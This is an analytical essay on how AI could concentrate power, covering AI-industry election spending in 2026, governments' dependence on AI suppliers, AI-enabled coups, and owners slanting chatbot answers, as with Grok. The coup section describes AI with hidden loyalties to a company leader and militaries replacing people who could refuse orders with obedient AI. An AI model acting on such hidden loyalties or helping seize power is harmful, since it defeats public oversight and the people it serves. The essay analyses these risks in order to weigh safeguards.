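Owners could influence governments lawfully, by funding campaigns or supplying products that governments depend on. They could gradually capture governments, so that elections continue but decide little. Or a small group could use AI to seize power in a coup. Lawful influence is already happening and leaves records. Gradual capture and AI-enabled coups are forecasts, and the only way to judge them is to ask what restrains powerful people today and whether AI would remove those restraints.

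### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

AI executives and investors gave mainly to super PACs, American campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, or about $1.2 million a seat, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

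Leading the Future followed the model that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, used in 2024. Sledge (2026) describes this model in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favor regulating the group's industry and rewarding allies in both parties. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the AI donors aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

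The biggest fight was a June primary in New York. Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race took 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. It is also unclear whether money decided the race, since Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

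The general election went badly for the industry. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats, who took control of Congress.

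*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) considers the two industries together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The super PACs could still claim many victories because, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out, they also backed candidates who were going to win anyway. AI groups supplied less than a third of the $250 million, so these results mostly reflect crypto's spending.

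These results count against the simplest version of B4, in which an industry with enough money chooses the legislature. They don't show how many votes the money moved, because super PACs may spend most where their candidate is struggling, and some of the losers might have lost by more without help. The industry itself seems to have concluded that money isn't enough. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

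AI fortunes could pay for far more than this. One percent of the $433 billion in shares that Herbst reports for Anthropic's founders and employees is $4.3 billion, about 55 times what all the AI super PACs spent. But the shareholders are thousands of people with different politics, and they could not all sell at that price. Each additional dollar would probably also have less effect, because voters learn little from an advertisement they have already seen many times.

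Companies can also deal with officials directly. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and President Trump signed it too. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. This looks like a larger success for the industry than anything it achieved in elections, but it is hard to say who influenced whom, because a president who already disliked regulation might have wanted much the same document.

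### Governments that depend on AI suppliers

A supplier has power over a government when the government would suffer more from losing the product than the supplier would from losing the sale. The time it takes to find a replacement matters most. If a tax agency could work without AI for three months and needed one month to switch to another company's model, its supplier couldn't demand much. If the agency would stop functioning within a week and switching would take a year, the supplier could demand almost anything, including changes to laws unrelated to taxes.

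In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that governments will find it hard to avoid this dependence. AI can now find large numbers of flaws in important software, so developers need it to find those flaws before attackers do, and to repair them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud committed with AI, and armies may eventually need it against other armies that use it. A country that distrusted the suppliers would still be defenseless without AI.

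This makes governments dependent on AI, but not necessarily on one company. Cotra notes that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. While that lasts, a government can threaten to switch companies. It can't do the same for the most advanced chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of them. A government can also give its suppliers orders that an ordinary customer can't, as the United States did with Nvidia.

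Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. When an AI company and a military disagree about how the military may use a model, either outcome carries a risk. If the company wins, a private firm has set limits on a public institution that voters control at least indirectly. If the military wins, it has removed one of the few outside checks on its use of AI. Which outcome is worse depends on who runs the company and the military, and on whether courts and legislators can review what they do.

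### Elections that decide little

In *Extreme power concentration* (updated December 2025), Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes how a few people could come to make all the important decisions without anyone canceling an election. She wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems.

Hadshar's account has three parts. In a power grab, someone uses AI to take over an existing institution. Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can easily influence governments or bypass them. "Epistemic interference" means that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it. Hadshar worries most about the three combining. Wealth buys political influence, influential people can control more of what others find out, and a badly informed public does less to stop either.

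Elections matter less in this account partly because governments would depend less on their citizens' work and partly because elections may come too rarely. If AI packed ten years of change into one, a president's four-year term would cover as much change as 40 years do now. Voters would be judging decisions that were already irreversible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said we might end up with "just a handful of people" controlling the political decisions that matter.

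Hadshar illustrates the process with an invented company, Apex AI:

1. In 2029, Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists are, and rivals follow within months.
2. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advice.
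3. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex's combined company 60 percent of the compute behind American AI systems.
4. The council's economic models predict collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal dies. Those models run on Apex's technology, which favors Apex too subtly for weaker AI systems to detect.

The president keeps the legal power to block the merger, but whoever produces the advice now has the real power. This is the most believable part of the story, because leaders already act on forecasts they can't check themselves. It is also where the process would be easiest to interrupt, since a second forecast from an unrelated company's model might give the president reason to doubt the first. That can't happen in Hadshar's scenario, because the whole council runs on one company's technology and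 everyone outside it has weaker AI. Neither condition holds if the leading companies stay as close as they are now.

Hadshar also considers whether one company could grow richer than the rest of the world combined, which would leave governments standing but unable to enforce decisions it disliked. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income. Suppose one did, and grew at a rate g each year while everyone else grew at 3 percent. After t years its size would be:

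company ÷ rest of the world = (1 ÷ 99) × ((1 + g) ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

The company would take 30 years to match everyone else if it grew by 20 percent a year, or seven if it doubled every year. Hadshar admits that this route is speculative and faces many complications. The company would have to keep a monopoly on the best AI throughout, and governments would have to let it grow while they could still tax it or break it up. AI prices are falling rapidly and rivals are only months behind, so such a long monopoly is unlikely unless something changes abruptly.

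The 2026 elections are some evidence that gradual capture has not happened yet. Voters changed control of Congress and rejected data centers almost everywhere they had a say. If developers built those data centers anyway, or if Congress made the same decisions about AI whoever won, that would be a sign of capture. It would not be proof, since legislatures fail to do what voters want for many ordinary reasons.

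### Coups that need fewer people

Even dictators depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI replaced those people, one person might be able to take over a country, even an established democracy.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, a plot known to 100 people has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of staying secret, while one known to five has a 90 percent chance. Real plotters pick people they trust, so the chances are neither equal nor independent, but each additional member is still another person who might talk.

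Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, assuming in each case that AI surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks.

| Risk factor | Who could exploit it | Check that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is loyal to an institution's leader | Heads of state and military leaders | Soldiers and officials who refuse orders |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Mainly leaders of AI companies | Safety tests and inspections |
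| Exclusive access to the most capable AI | Senior people in AI companies or governments | Opponents with comparable abilities |

AI loyalty to a leader is the simplest of these, because it needs neither secrecy nor a technical lead. Armies already expect obedience, and a head of state could press for AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about this but think that competition with other countries could lead them to move too quickly.

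An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the public while working for someone else. Thousands of AI workers may be copies of the same model, so one hidden loyalty could affect a whole government. The risk factors can also combine. If a company had replaced most of its staff with AI loyal to the chief executive, few employees would be left to notice a hidden loyalty in its next model.

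Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and this seems to count against these arguments. Hadshar and colleagues can fairly reply that past plotters needed people, and that we can learn much less from the record about plotters who don't. But 80,000 Hours also notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. This suggests that the risk of other forces fighting back was often a bigger obstacle than a shortage of willing soldiers. Replacing the plotters' own troops with machines does not remove that risk. The danger of a coup becomes much greater if the other forces also run on AI, and the same person controls it or can disable it.

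The argument depends heavily on how far armies automate, because while people still guard bases, repair equipment and approve strikes, many of them can refuse to take part. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI systems. They might fear that a very capable AI would pursue its own goals and turn on them, which 80,000 Hours gives as one reason that power might stay distributed.

Taking over one country would still fall far short of controlling the world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) focuses on seizing a country, but suggests that someone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with the country that leads in AI. Today the obvious target would be the United States. But other nuclear powers would still have their weapons and strong reasons to resist.

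### Whether a government could stop a company

A company that tried to seize power would first have to deal with its own country's government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares a private company, a single government and a group of governments as possible developers of AI that matches human abilities. It argues that a company is the least likely of the three to become a de facto world government, because the company's government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor the company's activities.

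This is a good objection to stories in which a chief executive takes over the world, but it assumes that the government will notice the threat in time. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice at the time. Nobody was trying to seize power, and the incident was far less serious than a coup, but officials who rely on companies to report problems will not hear about the ones the companies miss.

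A government must also want to act. The September commitment shows that a president with ample power to regulate AI companies may choose to leave audits to their boards. Acting could also be dangerous. By Cotra's argument about military dependence, if a country's defense ran on one company's AI, arresting the company's executives or cutting off its electricity might leave the country open to attack. The government therefore has the greatest advantage before it becomes dependent on the company, which is also when the company looks least threatening.

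A government strong enough to stop a company is also strong enough to take control of its AI, and the threat may come from the person in charge of that government. 80,000 Hours says that more oversight of AI companies could make one kind of power grab harder and another easier.

### Rivals, officials and the speed of change

Most powerful people, including most politicians, generals and billionaires, would lose from an extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours considers this one of the better reasons for optimism, because they will fight hard to keep what they have. Officials can leak documents, judges can block orders, and a laboratory can warn the public that a competitor is hiding something.

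The people who could resist have to notice the danger in time and then act together, but each might do better, at least for a while, by siding with the likely winner. A legislator who gets campaign help from an AI company may see it as a small favor and not as a threat to the legislature. Hadshar expects those seeking power to hide what they are doing, and argues that AI could help them persuade or confuse anyone who might object. Resistance is most likely when someone breaks a clear rule, by canceling an election, for example, and least likely when power shifts through a long series of contracts and exceptions.

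Democracies have restrained the very rich before, and *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) gives examples from ancient Greece to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. The 2026 elections also suggest that voters can react quickly. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Fifteen months later, opponents could mock a candidate for being the AI industry's choice.

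According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar accepts that people can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. But she replies that our institutions developed in a world where things happened at human speed and powerful people needed other people's labor. A three-year court case is a useful check on a company that changes slowly, but much less useful if the company can become several times as powerful before the judgment. The New Deal is also an imperfect precedent, because its supporters included millions of workers who could strike.

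The risk depends on how suddenly AI improves. Many of the most alarming scenarios assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one developer gets far ahead of the others. If that process is weak or soon stops, other developers catch up and institutions have years to respond. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated such an explosion would be, but says the evidence can't rule out an extreme one.

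Without an abrupt gain, exclusive access is much less dangerous, and a company has little chance of outgrowing the world. The other routes depend less on such a gain. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with obedient AI over 20 years, using models no better than other countries'. Gradual capture could also be slow, though voters would then have several elections in which to stop it.

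### A 23 percent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. It gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts at nearly everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

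In nonplus's estimate, more than half of the risk comes from routes that include a head of government. The two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. They are less likely mainly because the company would have to get past a government able to see and stop it. An alliance between a president and a company would remove that obstacle, which helps explain why nonplus ranks it so high. China's shortage of chips makes the autocratic route look unlikely in the next few years, but the estimate covers the rest of the century.

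Because of the two conditions, 23 percent is not the author's overall probability that this will happen. To get that, a reader has to multiply:

overall probability = 23% × chance of superintelligence this century × chance of solving alignment if it arrives

Someone who put those chances at 80 and 60 percent would get about 11 percent. Failing to solve alignment would not make the world safer, because the AI itself might then take control.

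nonplus describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges around them. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a bad assumption, but errors in the parts can multiply. Suppose a route requires five steps and someone's estimates for those steps give it a 4 percent chance. The route's true chance is 1.3 percent if every step is a fifth less likely than estimated, and 10 percent if every step is a fifth more likely.

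There is no record of past cases to correct such errors, and 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who have worked on the question. Hadshar's account, the report on coups and the 23 percent estimate all have ties to Forethought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. The ranking of the routes seems more trustworthy than the percentages, because it rests on the fact that governments, unlike AI companies, currently have armies.

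## How control of AI could direct persuasion, and persuasion protect control

Hundreds of millions of people consult AI companies' chatbots every week. A company that could use those conversations to change what voters want might weaken the elections and governments that are supposed to restrain it. This possibility links the two concerns, and it depends on premise A4, that a few actors direct AI persuasion.

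### Rich users and powerful suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded expert humans, and they describe two ways this could consolidate influence. Large companies, campaigns and governments could buy the best systems and use them in place of the professional persuaders they now employ. The companies that build the systems could also decide which positions their models will argue for. They would have this influence even if every campaign could rent the same model at the same price, because the model might argue well for one campaign and refuse to help another.

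The evidence for the user-side mechanism is fairly weak, because extra compute adds little persuasiveness and campaigns soon run out of people willing to listen. A campaign with $40 million could not reach ten times as many willing listeners as one with $4 million.

Suppliers already have an audience, and their models respond differently to users' political identities. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position in 93 percent of its answers and leaned toward the user's side. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and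 about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok usually refused, but when it answered, it gave conservatives strongly anti-abortion answers and liberals moderate ones.

All six systems readily adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so they were able to take sides on abortion too. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy, but also counts as policy any habits that emerge in training without anyone choosing them.

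Convovo, a research and design studio, found a much clearer partisan split when it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races in the 2026 midterms. It asked three times per race and told the models not to hedge. Yam News (2026) reports that when GPT named a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time (1,082 of 1,111 answers). Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time (952 of 1,038). GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375.

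Few voters would have seen these answers, because Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. *Grok Chooses Republicans, and OpenAI Chooses Democrats* (Syzov, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this point in its reply. But Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, got the apps to make largely the same recommendations by rewording the request. The results also depended on the setup. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

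The test shows that two leading suppliers' models can lean in opposite directions, but not that either company wanted this. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should have no political bias. A4 requires somebody to direct the persuasion, so a case in which an owner openly intervened is better evidence.

### Elon Musk and Grok

In 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a concern Musk has often raised.

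A developer can make such a change quickly by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. That same month, the researcher Simon Willison found that Grok searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

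The New York Times tested how far these changes went by asking older versions of Grok 41 political questions. Reporters recreated each version using a system prompt xAI had used at the time, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). So Musk could change Grok's answers, but not always in the direction he wanted.

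Timoneda found a later shift by comparing Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), Grok 3 adapted its answers to users on both sides. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped adapting to liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but it gave strong conservatives an average of 0.83. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, and the change nearly disappears. Timoneda notes that the change matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

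If Musk were using AI to win elections, Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, might show signs of it. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates, for each sentence, how likely its author is to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography scored as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats.

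Party favoritism turned out to be a poor explanation for this. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos found:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The score is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A Democrat with a score of −0.3 barely moves, a Republican with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and the most liberal politicians move left. Grokipedia may be describing each politician in the language their own supporters use.

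Koch and Posztos also looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference was indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). This counts against the idea that Musk used the encyclopedia to help particular candidates, though the groups are too small to rule out modest favoritism. Grok also publicly criticized Musk in November 2026 for being friendly on X with someone whom *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes as a Nazi.

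### Whether slanted answers change people's views

In the experiment *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without learning which kind they had. In one task they gave their opinions on political topics, and in another they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Both their opinions and their budgets moved toward the chatbot's politics, even when those politics conflicted with their own party's. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which summarizes these results, adds that recognizing the bias did little to protect people from its influence. The chatbots influenced people mainly through framing, such as presenting a choice as a matter of security or fairness.

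*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a smaller study, found that 59 percent of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31 percent after talking to a balanced one. These percentages represent 16 and 9 people, from only 83 participants split into three groups, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

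Slant can also affect people who only want help with writing. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views toward the model's. They think such influence is harder to correct than a newspaper's, because rival newspapers can criticize a published article, while nobody else sees a private chat. Audits like Timoneda's partly solve this problem, but xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so only people who saved its answers can still check them.

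These studies show that a slanted chatbot can change views within a session, but not that the effect builds up over months of ordinary use. The eight-week stealth experiment came closer to testing this and found little effect.

### The feedback loop

The worry is that whoever controls AI models could use them to shape public opinion, which could lead to favorable regulation that protects their control. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

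| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners change what models say | Musk and xAI changed Grok's answers | A third of the tested answers moved the other way |
| Models' answers change public opinion | Slanted chatbots changed views in short experiments | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect |
| Public opinion changes AI policy | Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 2026 | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research finding that policy often follows the powerful instead |
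| Policy protects the companies' control | A White House commitment left safety audits to the companies' own boards | The companies got this without first winning over the public |

No study has followed an owner's influence through all four links. The ballot measures are good evidence that the loop was not working in 2026, because public opinion turned against the AI industry while chatbot use was growing. But they can't show what would have happened if the companies had tried to prevent that shift with their chatbots.

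Even a working loop need not run out of control. Suppose an owner starts with some advantage and each trip around the loop returns a fraction g of the advantage that went in:

total advantage = initial advantage × (1 + g + g² + …) = initial advantage ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 0.1, the loop adds 11 percent to the advantage. If g is 0.9, the loop multiplies the advantage by ten, and if g is 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Because g is the product of all four links, one weak link keeps it small. If each link passes on half of its input, g is about 0.06. Nobody has measured g, but the weak effects of hidden persuasion suggest it is currently low.

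Owners could also influence government without changing public opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a government that buys a frontier model also adopts the rules the developer built into it, which moves some decisions about values from elected officials to the company.

### What happens when persuasion gets cheaper

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that whether cheaper persuasion helps the powerful depends on who else has it.

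The simplest version has one elite, meaning a person or group that governs but needs majority support for its policies. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite wants. It gains a benefit H if it gets that policy, and it can pay to change the share of the public that supports it. The cost rises faster than the size of the change, for example:

cost = k × (change in support)²

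With no future to consider, the elite will pay for a change only if it costs less than H. The largest change worth buying is therefore √(H/k). If H is 1 and k is 25, the limit is 20 percentage points. If AI cuts k to a quarter, the limit doubles to 40 points.

The elite also has to think ahead, because it may want the opposite policy next year. A public split 50–50 is the cheapest to move either way, so any change the elite makes to public opinion is toward an even split. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". The elite moves the public there faster as persuasion gets cheaper. Polarization here means only that the two sides are equal in size, not that they hate each other.

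The elite's incentives change in the two-elite version, where rivals who always want opposite policies take turns in power. An evenly divided public now endangers the current leader, because the rival can easily win it over at its next turn. The leader may prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that the rival won't find it worth overturning.

In an example of the two-period version, H is 1 and k is 25. Support for the leader's policy is at 60 percent, the leader is equally likely to want either policy next period, and a benefit next period is worth 90 percent of one today. The rival can afford to move opinion by up to 20 points, so the leader needs 70 percent support to lock the policy in. Raising support by 10 points costs 25 × 0.1², or 0.25. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, which exceeds the cost, so the leader raises support to 70 percent.

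If k falls to 6.25 for both sides, the rival can afford to move opinion by up to 40 points, so a lock requires 90 percent support. Moving opinion from 60 to 90 percent would cost the leader 6.25 × 0.3², or 0.56, which is more than the expected gain of 0.45, so the leader leaves it at 60 percent, where the rival can overturn it. In this example, lower persuasion costs for both sides prevent entrenchment. Similarly, in Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, neither side can deter the other when costs are low enough, and opinion converges on an even split.

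Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs, but A4 is about unequal access. If only the leader's k falls to 6.25, the rival can still move opinion by only 20 points, so 70 percent support is still enough for a lock. Reaching that level costs the leader 0.06, a quarter of the original cost. In the model, then, a fall in one side's persuasion costs is more dangerous than a fall in both sides' costs.

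The model is not based on data. It assumes that elites can buy any change in opinion they can afford, that only the elite in power can do so, and that the public never notices or resents the persuasion. It also assumes that two rival elites take turns in power on a fixed schedule, whatever the public thinks. A leader who could also use public opinion to stay in office would have a stronger reason to make that opinion hard for a rival to reverse.

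### A contest with unequal access

Suppose a state with four million adults votes on a tax on AI data centers. The AI industry opposes the tax. It has a large budget and the newest models, and it runs the assistants that many voters use. A residents' group supports the tax. About 40,000 voters are willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, and it would help the residents in this contest. One of the recruitment campaigns on Meta's platforms cost $2.64 per conversation. At that price, the residents could reach all 40,000 voters for about $106,000, while volunteers would need nearly 6,700 hours to hold the same number of ten-minute conversations. The industry can outspend the residents many times over, but it has only the same 40,000 people to talk to. Money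 would matter much more if there were millions of willing listeners.

The two campaigns would then largely cancel each other out. Suppose the industry's chatbot moves people by the full 13.9 points from the UK experiments and the residents' chatbot is 4.2 points weaker, the difference researchers found when they slowed and shortened AI's messages. If opinions are evenly spread and the weaker effect is simply subtracted from the stronger, the industry gains about 1,680 votes from the 40,000 people, instead of the 5,560 it would gain unopposed. The residents' campaign therefore removes 70 percent of the industry's gain, and the rest would matter only in a very close vote.

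If a supplier refused to let the residents use its model for this campaign, they could run an open-weight model instead. The small Llama model matched an older version of GPT-4o, which suggests that they would not fall far behind, and developers can change such a model's political leaning with further training. But an open-weight model would not let the residents reach the people who ask the industry's assistants about the tax.

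Those people could matter more than the campaigns' chatbots. By the earlier estimate, if 8 percent of adults asked chatbots about the election, a hidden slant would move about 1,100 people per million adults. In this state, that is 4,400 people if every company slanted its assistant's answers against the tax, but 1,100 if just one company with a quarter of the users did. Slanting is therefore most dangerous when the companies share an interest, or when one of them has most of the audience.

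### What a warning about bias does

A company that slants its assistant also risks making the assistant less credible. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much less persuasive that might make it. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind using only truthful arguments. Before the conversation, the researchers showed each participant one of four screens, chosen at random.

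| Screen before the conversation | Change in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| No information | −1.20 | – |
| AI may have biases, with no direction given | About the same | None detectable |
| ChatGPT's training data leans toward the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to that party | −0.86 | 28% |

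The warning's last screen included a real photograph of Sam Altman with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, depending on which party the participant opposed. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent with this one. People who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more, but they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

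So a reputation for partisanship makes a chatbot less persuasive, but nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect survived the strongest warning. If the same proportion held in the contest over data centers, the industry's chatbot would still move people by about 10 points, slightly more than the residents' 9.7. The residents' warning would cancel almost all of the industry's advantage if everyone saw it and believed it. They could not count on this, because a company with a financial interest in a tax does not necessarily favor either party, and warnings that named no party had no effect. The experiment did not test warnings about a company's own interests.

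Warnings can also make honest assistants less persuasive. ChatGPT gave participants truthful arguments for views that most economists hold, and it lost influence only because of what they had read about it. The owner of a slanted model could use such warnings against a more accurate rival.

Competition also discourages an obvious slant, but mainly on questions on which suppliers disagree, such as which party to support. Many suppliers may want the same answer on taxes and safety rules for AI companies, so a user who switches assistants could find the same slant. Neither Timoneda's audit nor Convovo's test covered those policies.

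## Proposed safeguards and the conflicts between them

If every AI company slanted its assistant against a tax on AI, users could not discover this by switching assistants. An inspector who could read the companies' instructions and training data might discover it. Such inspections target premise A4, that a few actors direct AI persuasion. Each argument needs all its premises, so a safeguard can succeed by making just one false.

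| Premise | Safeguards that target it |
|---|---|
| A1: AI persuades better than people do | Capability thresholds, accuracy checks |
| A2: It works on many people outside experiments | Bans on manipulative techniques, disclosure labels |
| A3: Effects last and rivals do not cancel them | Similar AI for rival campaigns |
| A4: A few actors direct it | Inspections for slant |
| B1: Few actors hold the inputs | Competition law, industrial policy, public compute |
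| B2: Competition does not erode their lead | Competition law, open-weight release |
| B3: People lose bargaining power | Wider ownership of AI capital |
| B4: Economic control becomes political control | Several AI suppliers for each government |
| B5: Existing checks fail | Rules for using AI, audits for hidden loyalties, shared access |

### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical and promised not to release a model that was still rated above medium with safeguards in place. A critical grade for persuasion meant, roughly, that a model could persuade almost anyone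 to act against their own interests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. It kept only risks that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and whose damage would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

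The evidence since then partly supports OpenAI's decision. AI out-argued professional canvassers in 2026, but it probably moved few votes because so few people talked to campaign chatbots. A test of a model's persuasiveness would not have shown this. But the measures OpenAI chose instead restrict its customers more than OpenAI itself, and they set no level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back.

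Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess. OpenAI had dropped this risk from its own framework but agreed to assess it in Europe by signing the code.

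Such a threshold is hard to set. Several models have already crossed the threshold of "more persuasive than human experts" without visibly changing an election, while no model is close to being "able to convince almost anyone of anything". A more useful threshold would combine a model's persuasive effect with the size of its audience, since a slightly persuasive assistant with 500 million users could matter more than a very persuasive one with 5,000.

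### Bans, accuracy checks and labels

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that meet four conditions:

1. They use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make decisions that they would not otherwise have made.
4. Those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

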